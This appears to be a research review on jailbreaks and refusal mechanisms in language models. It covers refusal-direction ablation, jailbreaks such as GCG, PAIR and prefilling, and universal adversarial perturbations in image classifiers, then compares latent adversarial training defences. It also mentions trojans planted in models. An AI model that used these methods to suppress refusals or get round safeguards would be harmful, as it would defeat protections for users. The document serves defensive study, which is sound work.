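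Ball and colleagues tested whether different jailbreaks have something in common, without assuming that it is the refusal direction. For each jailbreak type, they took 20 prompts that had worked and subtracted that type's jailbreak vector, or another type's, while the model processed them. On average, 0% to 14% of the jailbreaks still worked, depending on the vector and the model, compared with 57% to 71% when they subtracted a random vector of the same length. Subtracting the vector from GCG, whose suffixes are meaningless strings, blocked every jailbreak in the three models where they tested it.

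Subtracting a jailbreak vector moves a prompt back towards plain harmful requests, which the model refuses. Many vectors could do this even if their jailbreaks worked in different ways. Ball and colleagues also added the vectors to plain harmful requests. The models then complied with between 27% and 93% of the requests, compared with at most 19% for a random vector. The requests contained no jailbreak text, so each vector must contain much of what makes its jailbreak work. But the vectors also include changes in other directions, so the result does not isolate the effect of the refusal direction.

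### How restoration can block an attack that took another route

A strong enough refusal signal makes a model refuse almost anything, including a question about yoga. Adding the signal can therefore stop a jailbreak even if the jailbreak never suppressed it.

Suppose a model refuses when its refusal signal is above 2. Harmful requests average 5, but one borderline request scores only 2.5. A role-play jailbreak doesn't change that score but raises the threshold to 4, so the model complies. If a researcher then tries to restore the signal by setting it to the average of 5, the model refuses again, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that the jailbreak worked by lowering the signal. If the researcher had instead set the signal to 2.5, this request's own score, the model would still have complied.

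Timing can cause the same error. Ball and colleagues plotted a related signal, for harmfulness, during an ordinary refusal and found that it started high and faded towards the end of the answer. If the refusal signal fades in the same way, holding it at its starting level throughout an answer adds more than the jailbreak removed.

A jailbreak may also act earlier, by keeping the model from recognising the harm. If a model recognises harm first and then decides to refuse, restoring the refusal signal can block such a jailbreak, just as setting off a fire alarm by hand empties a building even if someone has covered the smoke detector. Blocking a jailbreak this way therefore doesn't show that it acted on the refusal signal directly.

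There is some evidence that models first identify harm and then refuse in a separate stage. Wang and colleagues cite Zhao and colleagues (2025) as showing that models encode harmfulness and refusal differently, and so describe their own refusal vectors as downstream of the step where a model identifies harm. Zou and colleagues (2023) found that adversarial suffixes hardly change a model's representation of harmfulness, whereas Arditi and colleagues found that a suffix strongly suppresses the refusal direction. Both could be true if the suffix acts after the model identifies harm but before it refuses. *HARC* measured the harmfulness and refusal directions separately and found that successful jailbreaks can move them in opposite ways.

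The distinction is less clear in practice because the usual refusal direction may mix harmfulness with refusal. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that their direction might represent "harm" or "danger". Gemma's answer about yoga fits this reading, since it called yoga dangerous instead of just declining. Ball and colleagues made a model refuse harmless questions by adding their harmfulness vector, so a vector that causes refusal does not necessarily represent refusal itself.

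Arditi and colleagues traced how one attack weakens the refusal signal in Qwen-1.8B. The eight attention heads that contribute most to the refusal direction normally attend to the harmful request. When an adversarial suffix follows the request, their attention shifts to the suffix, so they contribute much less to the refusal signal. Random suffixes of the same length do not have this effect. The analysis covers only one adversarial suffix in one small model.

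A good control would apply the same restoration to harmless requests written in the style of the jailbreak. If the model refused those too, restoration would be forcing refusals rather than repairing the model's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Yu and colleagues report something close to this control. They write that, with the direction restored, the three models' MMLU scores stayed within a point of the originals, and Llama-3-8B's score on an open-ended conversation test fell only from 7.24 to 7.07 out of 10. A model that refused everything could not score so well. These results are hard to reconcile with Arditi and colleagues' finding that raising the same component makes models refuse harmless requests. Yu and colleagues may have mixed up the two conditions, because they label these scores with their abbreviation for ablation. If the scores come from models with the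 direction removed, they are not evidence about restoration.

Even so, the restoration results fit jailbreaks that suppress the direction better than jailbreaks that leave it alone. A jailbreak with another strong way to avoid refusal should often still work when the signal returns to its normal level, and few did. The evidence is strongest for FlipAttack, because Coalson and Hong measured an almost complete loss of the signal before they restored it. It is weaker for rewriting attacks such as PAIR, which may hide the harm from the model before any refusal signal forms.

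### More than one direction

Kirch and colleagues, whose probes transferred poorly between attacks, used them to steer models. They used a linear probe to move every activation by the same vector, and a small neural network to adjust activations in steps until the network predicted a successful jailbreak. The network-guided changes raised attack success on 100 plain harmful requests more than the linear ones did, in the best cases to nearly double the baseline. Network-guided steering in the opposite direction also reduced harmful answers more than linear steering did. Kirch and colleagues conclude that the features behind jailbreak success are non-linear.

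Kirch and colleagues' comparison varies two things at once, because the network-guided method also computes a separate change for each activation. The linear probe's direction also differs from the refusal direction. In Yu and colleagues' tests, which used different requests, ablating the refusal direction more than tripled Gemma-7B's rate of harmful answers. A linear intervention can therefore be very effective with the right direction, and Kirch and colleagues' result is not good evidence that refusal itself is non-linear.

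Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, provide stronger evidence that refusal involves more than one direction. They search for directions that turn refusal off when ablated and on when added, while changing the model's answers to harmless requests as little as possible, rather than averaging activations. The directions they find have fewer side effects. Ablating the usual difference-in-means direction lowered Gemma-2-9B's TruthfulQA score from 61.1 to 52.8, while ablating theirs lowered it only to 56.7. Some of what the usual method removes therefore has little to do with refusal.

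They then looked for whole regions of such directions. A cone contains every combination of a set of basis vectors with weights that are not negative:

$$\mathcal{R}_N = \Big\{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i \mathbf{b}_i \;\Big|\; \lambda_i \ge 0\Big\} \setminus \{\mathbf{0}\}$$

A cone with one basis vector is a single direction, and a cone with two is a wedge. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions that control refusal in every Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 model they tested. They checked each cone by ablating 256 directions sampled from it. Ablation failed to turn off refusal for more of the sampled directions as the number of dimensions grew, especially in smaller models, so five is not an exact count of a model's refusal mechanisms.

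A cone might also contain many versions of one mechanism. Its basis vectors are orthogonal, but later layers can mix them, so they may not be independent. Wollschläger and colleagues found that ablating one refusal direction could weaken an orthogonal one several layers later. They therefore searched for directions whose strength at each layer does not change when the others are ablated. They found several. Ablating any one of them broke refusal more often than ablating a random direction, although each new direction had less effect than those found before it. In Gemma-2-2B, ablating four or more together broke refusal more often than ablating the difference-in-means direction.

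When a model has several independent directions, ablating just one is often enough to stop refusal, which suggests that many refusals need several of these directions at once. Extra directions of this kind give an attacker more targets. They would make the model safer if any one of them were enough to produce a refusal, because the others would take over when an attacker suppressed one. Coalson and Hong likewise argue that whatever redundancy exists in current models does not protect them.

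Jailbreaks could avoid suppressing the usual refusal direction by suppressing an independent one, but only if a prompt can do that. Wollschläger and colleagues tested this by searching for adversarial suffixes that suppress such a direction. The suffixes they found greatly reduced that direction and jailbroke the model 36% of the time, about as often as ablating it did.

This shows that prompts can reach a second direction, but not that the attack worked through it alone. Wollschläger and colleagues also optimised the suffixes to make the model start a compliant answer, so the suffixes may have suppressed the usual refusal direction as well. A direct test would search for new jailbreaks while holding the usual direction at its normal level. Any that worked would prove that attackers don't need to suppress it. The restoration experiments instead replayed jailbreaks that already worked while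 the direction was free to change, so they can't show what attackers would find if it were held fixed.

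## Shared perturbations in image classifiers

The closest precedent for defending a model against a shared weakness comes from image classifiers. An ordinary attack on a classifier uses a per-input perturbation, a slight change to the pixels computed separately for each image. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) found in *Universal adversarial perturbations* that a single fixed change, called a universal perturbation, can make a classifier err on most images. Other researchers then trained classifiers to resist universal perturbations and measured how well those classifiers withstood per-input attacks.

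### One change that fools a network on most images

A vector *v* is a universal perturbation if it is small and changes the label *k̂* that the network gives to most images *x*:

$$\|v\|_p \le \xi, \qquad \Pr_{x}\big[\hat{k}(x+v) \ne \hat{k}(x)\big] \ge 1-\delta$$

Here ξ limits the size of the change, and δ is the share of images that may keep their label. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues find such a vector by starting with *v* = 0 and going through a set of images. Whenever *v* fails to change an image's label, they add the smallest extra change that takes the image across the decision boundary, the surface where the network switches from one label to another. They shrink *v* if its size exceeds ξ, and stop once it changes the labels of enough images in the set.

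The experiments used six networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The perturbation could change each pixel value by at most 10 on a scale of about 250, a change that is hard to see. The table gives the fooling rate, the percentage of images whose label changed, on 50,000 images not used to compute the perturbation.

| Perturbation computed on | Fooling rate on that network | Fooling rates on the other five |
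|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 93.7 | 42.1 to 71.8 |
| CaffeNet | 93.3 | 39.9 to 74.0 |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0 | 45.5 to 50.5 |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9 | 39.2 to 46.2 |
| VGG-16 | 78.3 | 55.8 to 73.1 |
| VGG-19 | 77.8 | 53.6 to 73.5 |

Later methods are more effective. *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021) lists one that fools VGG-16 on 97.4% of images. Newer kinds of model are also vulnerable. *LAMP* (2026) computes universal perturbations for models that take several images at once along with text.

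A network has many universal perturbations. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reordered the images used to compute the perturbation, they got a different vector. No two of five such vectors for GoogLeNet had a cosine similarity above 0.1. A perturbation computed from only 500 images, fewer than one per category, fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of new images.

To explain this, the researchers computed the smallest per-input perturbation *r*(*x*) for many images. This vector is perpendicular to the decision boundary, so it shows which way the boundary faces near that image. A small number of directions accounted for much of the variation among these vectors, which would have spread evenly over the whole space if the boundary faced unrelated ways near different images. A random vector from the subspace spanned by the 100 leading directions fooled CaffeNet on about 38% of new images, compared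 with 10% for a random vector of the same length from the whole space. A universal perturbation of that length fooled it on 85%, so the shared subspace explains only part of the effect.

### Flat and curved boundaries

In a second paper, *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (2017), Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues proved two theorems about when universal perturbations must exist. In both, the distance from each image to the nearest boundary is 1.

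The flat-boundary theorem assumes that the boundary near each image is roughly flat, and that the vectors *r*(*x*), called normals, lie almost entirely in one subspace with *m* dimensions. If at least 1 − η of each normal's length lies in that subspace, and the flatness extends far enough, there is a vector no longer than

$$\rho = \frac{\sqrt{e\,m}}{\delta\,(1-\eta)}$$

that changes the label of at least 1 − δ of images when someone either adds or subtracts it. The proof picks a random vector of length ρ in the subspace. Its component along any one normal is typically about ρ/√*m*, which is more than the distance to the boundary for most images. Since random vectors succeed this often on average, at least one particular vector must succeed at least as often.

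For real networks, this bound is too weak to explain much. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues note that the normals typically need more dimensions than there are classes. With *m* = 1,000, δ = 0.15 and η = 0, the theorem allows a universal perturbation to be about 350 times as long as the smallest per-input one. Random noise would need to be about 390 times as long for an image with 150,000 pixel values. The perturbation that fooled CaffeNet on 85% of images was only about 40 times as long, by a rough calculation from the figures in the first paper.

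The curved-boundary theorem drops the assumption about normals. It assumes that there is a subspace of *m* dimensions in which the boundary near almost every image has positive curvature, meaning that it bends around the image. A person in a long corridor can walk parallel to the wall without reaching it, but in a round room the same walk ends at the wall. More precisely, for at least 1 − β of the directions in the subspace, the boundary must curve at least as tightly as a circle of radius 1/κ. Then there is one vector, with no need to try its opposite, that fools at least 1 − δ − β of images and is no longer than

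$$\rho = \frac{1}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{m}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{\kappa}}$$

With κ = 0.1, *m* = 100 and δ = 0.1, this length is about 5.6. The flat-boundary theorem gives 165 for the same *m* and δ.

To test the assumption, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used LeNet, a small network, on CIFAR-10, a set of small images. They used 100 training images to find the directions in which the decision boundary curved most on average. Random vectors from the subspace of these directions fooled the network on nearly 85% of new images, about as often as perturbations from the original algorithm. Random vectors from the subspace of normals fooled it less often. The high-curvature subspaces of two different networks also overlapped, which would explain why universal perturbations transfer between networks.

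Gupta, Sinha and colleagues (2019) also found evidence for nearly flat boundaries. In *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, they fitted flat surfaces to the boundaries between pairs of handwritten digits in a small network, and the fit was close (an R² of at least 0.9) for 38 of 81 boundaries. The theorems give sufficient conditions, so both explanations could hold in different networks, or in different parts of one network.

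A classifier may also depend on the directions that make it vulnerable. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018) argues that networks classify images using the same directions that universal perturbations exploit, so suppressing a network's response to them would also reduce accuracy. The refusal direction is similar, since an ordinary model uses it to refuse.

### Training against universal perturbations

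The simplest defence is to compute some universal perturbations, add them to training images and continue training with the correct labels. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues did this for VGG-F with a pool of ten perturbations. A new perturbation computed for the retrained network had a fooling rate of 76.2%, down from 93.7%. After a second round with ten new perturbations the rate was 80.0%, and further rounds did not bring it below 76.2%. In their second paper, they attribute this to the variety of universal perturbations, because a network that has learned to resist ten directions is still vulnerable to others in the same subspace.

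Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Adversarial Training*, instead let the perturbation change along with the network. Their method updates the weights *w* on a batch of images, updates one shared perturbation δ to make the loss larger, and repeats:

$$\min_{w}\; \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(w,\, x_i+\delta,\, y_i)$$

In the formula of Mądry and colleagues, the maximum over perturbations is inside the average over images, so each image gets its own worst perturbation. Universal adversarial training makes the attacker choose one perturbation for all the images, and it takes about twice as long as ordinary training.

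Shafahi and colleagues compared several ways of training the same kind of network on CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracy in percent. Universal and per-input perturbations had the same size limit. The per-input attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which improves a perturbation over many small steps.

| Training | Unmodified images | Universal perturbation | Per-input attack |
|---|---|---|---|
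| Ordinary | 95.2 | 9.2 | 0.0 |
| Per-input, one-step attack | 91.4 | 51.0 | 0.0 |
| Per-input, PGD | 87.3 | 86.1 | 45.8 |
| Universal | 93.5 | 91.8 | 17.2 |
| Universal, different update rule (ADAM) | 94.3 | 91.6 | 2.6 |

Universal training raised accuracy under a universal perturbation from 9.2% to 91.8%, compared with 86.1% for per-input training with PGD. Most of the difference between the two training methods comes from accuracy on unmodified images. The universal perturbation lowered the per-input network's accuracy by about one point and the universally trained network's by nearly two.

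Training against a shared perturbation also worked on the larger ImageNet dataset, where it raised a ResNet-101 network's accuracy under universal perturbation from 7.2% to 74.4%. It worked even though, according to Shafahi and colleagues, no ImageNet model could resist per-input perturbations of the same size.

Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2018), in *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*, trained networks by dividing each batch of images into groups and computing one perturbation for each group. Groups of one give per-input training, and larger groups make the perturbations more like universal ones. On CIFAR-10, the smallest universal perturbation they could find that caused errors on 75% of images had a size of 14.9 for the undefended network. Training with groups of 64 raised this to about 44 and lowered accuracy on unmodified images from 93.3% to about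 90%. Every variant they tried, including ordinary per-input training, did better than training on precomputed perturbations. *Universal Adversarial Training with Class-Wise Perturbations* (2021) extends the method of Shafahi and colleagues by using a separate perturbation for each class. Zhang and colleagues report that this made networks much more robust.

These accuracies depend on the attacks that the researchers ran. *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations* (Xu and Singh, 2024) instead reports certified accuracy, the share of images that a network provably classifies correctly under any universal perturbation up to a given size. Its training method reached 35.62%, compared with 1.51% for earlier universal training. The earlier networks' low figure may only reflect a proof technique that is too weak for them, so it doesn't show that a successful attack exists. But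 it does mean that the evidence for their robustness comes almost entirely from failed attacks.

A recent defence resembles latent adversarial training more closely. *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Sun, Sun and Zhao, 2025) reports that universal perturbations lower the entropy of a network's deeper layers, so a few neurons dominate each layer's output. The method changes clean images until they produce this low entropy, then trains the network to classify them correctly. It imitates the internal effect of an attack without computing universal perturbations, much as Yu and colleagues imitate jailbreaks by ablating the refusal direction. However, it still perturbs the image.

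Across seven networks, this training reduced the success of targeted attacks, which push images towards a chosen label, from 79.4% to 2.8%. Those tests used perturbations computed on the original networks. When Sun and colleagues ran the same attack program on six of the repaired networks, it succeeded 23.6% of the time on average, ranging from 5.8% to 40.9%. The old perturbations had succeeded only about 2.6% of the time on these six, so testing with them understated the remaining weakness ninefold. The researchers kept the same attack settings, and an attacker who tuned them to the defence might do better. The training was also less effective against attacks that accept any wrong label, which still succeeded 30% of the time, down from over 90%.

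### Why resisting a shared perturbation is easier

A network that resists every per-input perturbation up to some size must also resist every universal perturbation of that size. The attacker who can choose a different perturbation for each image is free to choose the same one every time, so having the choice can never make the attack weaker. Mummadi and colleagues write this as an inequality between worst-case losses over a set *S* of allowed perturbations:

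$$\max_{\delta \in S}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(x+\delta,\,y)\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

A network can be vulnerable to per-input attacks even if no single perturbation fools it on many images. Suppose each of 100 images has its own small perturbation that fools the network, and none of these perturbations works on any other image. A universal attack using one of them succeeds on 1% of the images, while a per-input attack succeeds on all of them.

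The results on CIFAR-10 come close to this extreme. The two universally trained networks in the table have almost the same accuracy under universal perturbation, 91.8% and 91.6%, but 17.2% and 2.6% under per-input attack. High accuracy under universal perturbation is therefore weak evidence of resistance to per-input attacks. Universal training helped somewhat, since the ordinary network got every image wrong under per-input attack. But PGD may not find every successful perturbation, so even 17.2% could be too high.

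Mummadi and colleagues found a trade-off between the two kinds of robustness on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes in which the network labels every pixel. They compared a network trained on per-input perturbations with one trained on perturbations shared by five images. The two performed about equally well on unmodified scenes. The table gives the size of the smallest perturbation the researchers found that made the network output the labels for a street scene of the attacker's choice, so higher numbers mean a more robust network.

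| Training | Per-input attack | Universal attack |
|---|---|---|
| Per-input | 11 | 62.5 |
| Shared | 5.9 | 111.7 |

They suggest that this is because a shared perturbation can only add structure to a scene, such as faint outlines of the attacker's target. A per-input perturbation can also erase existing structure, for example by weakening the edge of a windowsill, because the attacker knows where the windowsill is. A network trained on shared perturbations mostly learns to ignore added structure and gets little training against erasure.

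Role-play templates are also fixed, while PAIR tailors its wording to each request. If training on a shared perturbation leaves language models vulnerable to some attacks, as it does classifiers, those attacks are likely to include ones that rewrite the prompt for each request.

### How training changes the shared directions

Gupta and colleagues tested whether a network's per-input perturbations still share directions after adversarial training, using a small network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Before adversarial training, a random vector from the subspace of the five leading directions fooled the network on 36% of images. After adversarial training, they computed new perturbations and repeated the test, and the rate fell to 1.7%. The new perturbations were also spread over many more directions. Gupta and colleagues conclude that per-input perturbations in adversarially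 trained models no longer share a direction, and therefore that no single vector can fool such a model often.

The fall to 1.7% doesn't establish this by itself, because a network that is harder to fool in general will resist random vectors from any subspace. The wider spread of the new perturbations is better evidence, since it doesn't depend on how often they succeed. But the researchers computed the perturbations with a one-step attack, which may find poor directions in a network trained to resist attack. They also tested only one small network on a simple task.

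Larger networks still have universal perturbations after adversarial training, but of a different kind. Mummadi and colleagues found that an undefended ImageNet network gave nearly every perturbed image the same wrong label, whereas adversarially trained networks gave a wider variety of labels. The perturbations needed to fool the adversarially trained networks were clearly visible. On Cityscapes, these perturbations contained recognisable parts of the scene that the attacker wanted the network to report. This suggests that adversarial training can remove the shared directions that need only a small change to the image and leave ones that need a much larger change. Mummadi and colleagues also recommend checking whether vulnerability is still linked to accuracy in defended networks, because the evidence for that link came from undefended ones.

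### Two predictions for language models

If language models behave like these classifiers, a model trained to refuse while its refusal direction is ablated should resist that ablation, and jailbreaks that depend on the direction, better than it resists attacks tailored to individual requests. The gap is hard to predict because it varied widely even between two networks that Shafahi and colleagues trained in nearly the same way. To measure it, researchers can ablate the direction in the trained model and also search for a separate jailbreak for each request.

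The classifier results also suggest that the refusal direction will change during training. A researcher who ablates the original direction in the trained model may therefore be misled, as in the test where Sun and colleagues used old perturbations. A fairer test would recompute the direction from the trained model's activations. If ablating the new direction stops refusal as easily as before, training has only moved the weakness, as retraining on precomputed perturbations mostly did for VGG-F. If no single direction works any more, the result is closer to that of Gupta and colleagues. Even then, tailored attacks may succeed. The CIFAR-10 network trained on per-input perturbations lost only about one point of accuracy to a universal perturbation, but it misclassified 54% of images under per-input attack.

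The comparison is loose, partly because a universal perturbation changes the input while ablation changes activations. *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations* (2017) connects the two for images by looking for the input change that most alters a hidden layer. According to Zhang and colleagues, a perturbation computed this way from only 64 images fools networks on more than 60% of images. A prompt gives an attacker much less control over activations because tokens are discrete. But the attacker can rewrite the whole request, while the classifier studies allow only slight changes to an image.

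The proof that per-input robustness implies universal robustness also requires both attackers to choose from the same set of perturbations. Ablation and prompts are different sets, so a model could fail under ablation and still resist every jailbreak. The first prediction is therefore a guess from experience with classifiers and does not follow from the inequality. Ablation also removes a different amount from each activation, always along the same line, so it is not one fixed vector.

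Refusal may also be simpler than image classification, because a model mostly either refuses or complies. In a linear classifier with two classes, the boundary is flat, so the best direction for pushing one input across it is also the best for every other input on the same side. If refusal worked like this, a shared direction would be unsurprising, and a model that resisted perturbations along it would also resist tailored attacks of the same size. But Wollschläger and colleagues found several independent directions, which suggests that refusal is more complicated and that tailored attacks have more directions to exploit.

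## Training a model to refuse while its activations are perturbed

Latent adversarial training methods differ mainly in how they perturb the model's activations. Some search for any damaging perturbation, some search for one that produces a specific harmful answer, and some only ablate the refusal direction. Training only against ablation takes the least compute and depends most on the claim that jailbreaks converge on a shared direction.

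### Untargeted perturbations

In untargeted LAT, the trainer runs an input up to a chosen layer and searches for a harmful perturbation there using PGD, the method that image researchers use on pixels. Each step of the search moves the perturbation in the direction that raises the loss fastest:

$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi_\varepsilon\Big(\delta + \eta\,\nabla_\delta L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\,y\big)\Big)$$

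Here η is the step size, and Π shrinks the perturbation back to size ε whenever it grows larger. Casper and colleagues also clip the perturbed activations to the range of values in the current batch, so that the search is less likely to reach regions the model never uses. The trainer then holds the perturbation fixed and updates the weights to lower the same loss.

The training examples are ordinary desirable ones, and the training objective has no separate term for preserving the model's usefulness. The researchers trained with several values of ε to measure how much normal performance the model lost as it became more robust. Every step of the search adds a forward and a backward pass through the layers above the perturbation. In Llama-2-7B they perturbed layer 4 of 32, so each step involved most of the network.

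Their evidence that this helps against unforeseen attacks is strongest for images. They tested an image classifier on 18 kinds of attack not used in training, and plotted accuracy under attack against accuracy on clean images. LAT improved the area under the curve of best trade-offs between the two by 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did. For a text classifier tested on prompts that people had written to fool it, the advantage was 1.1%.

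Results in chat models were mixed. Casper and colleagues planted trojans, hidden triggers that cause a fixed response, and then tried to remove them without using the triggers. LAT did better than adversarial training on one dataset and worse on another, and some settings made the trojans stronger. The researchers did not test jailbreaks. They warn that the results depend heavily on the choice of layer, and say they know of no principled way to choose ε.

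### Targeted perturbations

A language model can fail to refuse in many harmless ways, such as by writing nonsense, and an untargeted search may waste its effort on these. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore give the adversary a harmful answer to aim for. Each training example has a harmful prompt *x*, a refusal and a harmful answer. The adversary minimises

$$L_{\text{attack}} = -\log P(y_{\text{harm}}\mid x,\delta) - \log\big(1-P(y_{\text{refuse}}\mid x,\delta)\big), \qquad \|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon$$

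The first term rewards a perturbation for making the harmful answer more likely, and the second for making the refusal less likely. The trainer then swaps the two answers and updates the weights with the perturbation still in place:

$$L_{\text{defence}} = -\log P(y_{\text{refuse}}\mid x,\delta) - \log\big(1-P(y_{\text{harm}}\mid x,\delta)\big)$$

The adversary perturbs only the activations of the prompt's tokens, at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 at once, with a separate size limit for each layer.

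To keep the model useful, the trainer adds a second loss, computed on harmless conversations with unperturbed activations. For Llama-2-7B, this loss rewards the model for reproducing helpful answers. For Llama-3-8B, it penalises the model for departing from the original model's predictions, as measured by the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the KL penalty usually preserved performance better.

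By their count, this method takes nine times as much computation as ordinary refusal training, and R2D2, which trains on suffixes that it keeps optimising with GCG, takes 6,558 times as much. The table gives the attack success rates for Llama-3-8B under each method, in percent. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer.

| Attack | Undefended | Refusal training | With LAT |
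|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 8.9 | 14.3 | 3.3 |
| GCG | 19.7 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| Prefilling | 48.8 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
| Many-shot examples with GCG | 16.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |

The last column reflects both LAT and training against perturbations of the model's token embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer. In Llama-2-7B, training with embedding perturbations but without LAT had already cut GCG's success rate from 16.8% to 1.9%, so LAT could reduce it only slightly further. The Llama-3 model's score on MMLU, the general knowledge test, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%, and the researchers still jailbroke it with prompts they found by hand.

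In some rows, changing the judge affects these rates more than changing the defence does. With a second judge, PAIR's success rate on the undefended Llama-3-8B was 54.0% instead of 8.9%, although the methods compared similarly overall. In a further test, training with an untargeted adversary protected about as well against most attacks but much less well against GCG and prefilling, so giving the adversary a harmful target does seem to help.

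### Ablating the refusal direction

Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that one perturbation shared by all prompts might better target the main mechanism behind harmful answers. Yu and colleagues' method, refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT), is close to this idea. At each layer, it uses one direction for all harmful prompts, and it needs no search.

1. Every four training steps, run 32 harmful and 32 harmless training prompts through the model and compute a new refusal direction at each layer.
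2. With probability 0.5, remove the direction from the activations of the harmful prompts in the current batch, in the last 75% of the layers.
3. Train the model to refuse the harmful prompts and to answer harmless ones, whose activations stay unchanged.

Recomputing the direction matters because the weights, and therefore the activations, change during training. The total loss, with *p* = 0.5, is

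$$L = -p\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log P(y_{\text{refuse}}\mid x,\ \text{ablated})\big] - (1-p)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log P(y_{\text{refuse}}\mid x)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log P(y_{\text{help}}\mid x')\big]$$

where *x* is a harmful prompt and *x*′ a harmless one. The last term protects usefulness. It covers 5,000 harmless conversations and 150 prompts from XSTest, a set of harmless requests that look harmful, such as questions about how to "kill" a computer program.

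ReFAT has no size limit ε. Each activation loses however much of it lies along the direction, as the paper's projection formula specifies:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - \hat{\mathbf{r}}\hat{\mathbf{r}}^{\top}\mathbf{h} + \bar{\mathbf{r}}_{\text{harmless}}$$

The last term resets the component to its average on harmless prompts. Yu and colleagues use the full formula when they attack a finished model, but drop this term during training because it slowed training and helped little. Their training loss, as printed, instead subtracts the whole difference in means from the activation. In the earlier two-number example, where harmful prompts averaged (5, 1) and harmless ones (1, 1), the activation (4.6, 2.3) would become (1, 2.3) under the full formula, (0, 2.3) without the last term, and (0.6, 2.3) under the printed loss. The differences are small in this example, but they make the method harder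 to reproduce exactly.

ReFAT needs little extra compute because it adds only the forward passes used to compute the directions. With 32 prompts in a batch, running 64 extra prompts every four steps adds half a forward pass per step. Yu and colleagues estimate that for each forward and backward pass in ordinary training, LAT needs 11 forward and 11 backward passes, while ReFAT needs 1.5 forward passes and 1 backward pass.

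Keeping the direction fixed may work better than recomputing it. *Beyond Surface Alignment* describes DeepRefusal, a related method that ablates the direction at random and also trains the model to recover from harmful openings. On Llama-3-8B, one fixed direction gave a better balance of robustness and general ability than recomputed directions or a separate direction for each layer. In the same study, ablating too rarely left the model vulnerable, while ablating too often caused over-refusal.

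### ReFAT's results

The table gives Yu and colleagues' results for Llama-3-8B, in percent. The first four columns of numbers are attack success rates, and the last is the share of XSTest prompts that the model answered. Continuous adversarial training (CAT) perturbs token embeddings.

| Training | Plain request | GCG | PAIR | Direction ablated | XSTest answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.4 | 27.1 | 29.9 | 53.3 | 97.2 |
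| Refusal training | 4.9 | 28.3 | 29.1 | 50.8 | 96.4 |
| R2D2 | 4.8 | 22.5 | 19.4 | 43.9 | 90.2 |
| CAT | 7.4 | 11.8 | 16.1 | 36.5 | 96.6 |
| LAT | 3.3 | 9.1 | 20.7 | 45.0 | 98.0 |
| ReFAT | 7.6 | 13.3 | 11.5 | 10.4 | 97.6 |

The comparison with the refusal-trained model is the most informative, because that model learned from the same refusals without ablation. It was no more robust to GCG or PAIR than the original model. ReFAT cut the success rates of both attacks by more than half, so the improvement came from ablation during training. Training with ablation also made the model much less dependent on the original refusal mechanism. Under ablation, the ReFAT model fulfilled 10.4% of harmful requests, the same share that the original model fulfilled without any attack.

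Under ablation, the ReFAT model sometimes began an answer in a friendly, compliant tone and then refused. Yu and colleagues observe that a compliant opening usually leads the original model to give a full harmful answer.

The LAT model resisted GCG better than the ReFAT model did, yet ablating the refusal direction still succeeded against it 45.0% of the time. A model can therefore become more robust to jailbreaks while still depending heavily on the refusal direction, perhaps because prompts can no longer suppress the direction as easily. If so, a model that fails under ablation isn't necessarily easy to jailbreak.

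Because of limited resources, Yu and colleagues tested only one LAT model, which Sheshadri and colleagues had released. It was trained on different data from the ReFAT model, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the perturbation. On the other two models, ReFAT reduced GCG's success rate from 63.5% to 16.6% (Mistral-7B) and from 61.4% to 11.6% (Gemma-7B), but Yu and colleagues did not test LAT on either.

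Yu and colleagues give two examples of GCG prompts that still beat ReFAT. The Llama-3 model answered one in Italian and the other in slangy English. They suggest that ReFAT misses these cases because the harmless prompts used to compute the refusal direction are in standard English, and they recommend using more varied prompts. Two examples can't show how common such failures are. The choice of prompts may not fully explain them either, since the English direction also controls refusal in many other languages. Once the trainer removes that direction, the model's remaining signals of harm may be weaker in those languages.

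### Attempts to reproduce the results

Coalson and Hong left ReFAT out of their comparison because it has no official implementation and they could not reliably reproduce its reported results. Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) trained their own ReFAT models for *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models*, and their results differ most from the original ReFAT paper's on PAIR. The table compares attack success rates (%) before and after ReFAT in those two papers.

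| Model and attack | Yu and colleagues | Yi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, GCG | 27.1 → 13.3 | 20.8 → 0.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, PAIR | 29.9 → 11.5 | 62.4 → 23.9 |
| Mistral-7B, GCG | 63.5 → 16.6 | 52.8 → 13.8 |
| Mistral-7B, PAIR | 69.7 → 21.8 | 85.5 → 72.3 |
| Gemma-7B, GCG | 61.4 → 11.6 | 6.3 → 0.0 |
| Gemma-7B, PAIR | 38.4 → 8.8 | 68.6 → 56.6 |

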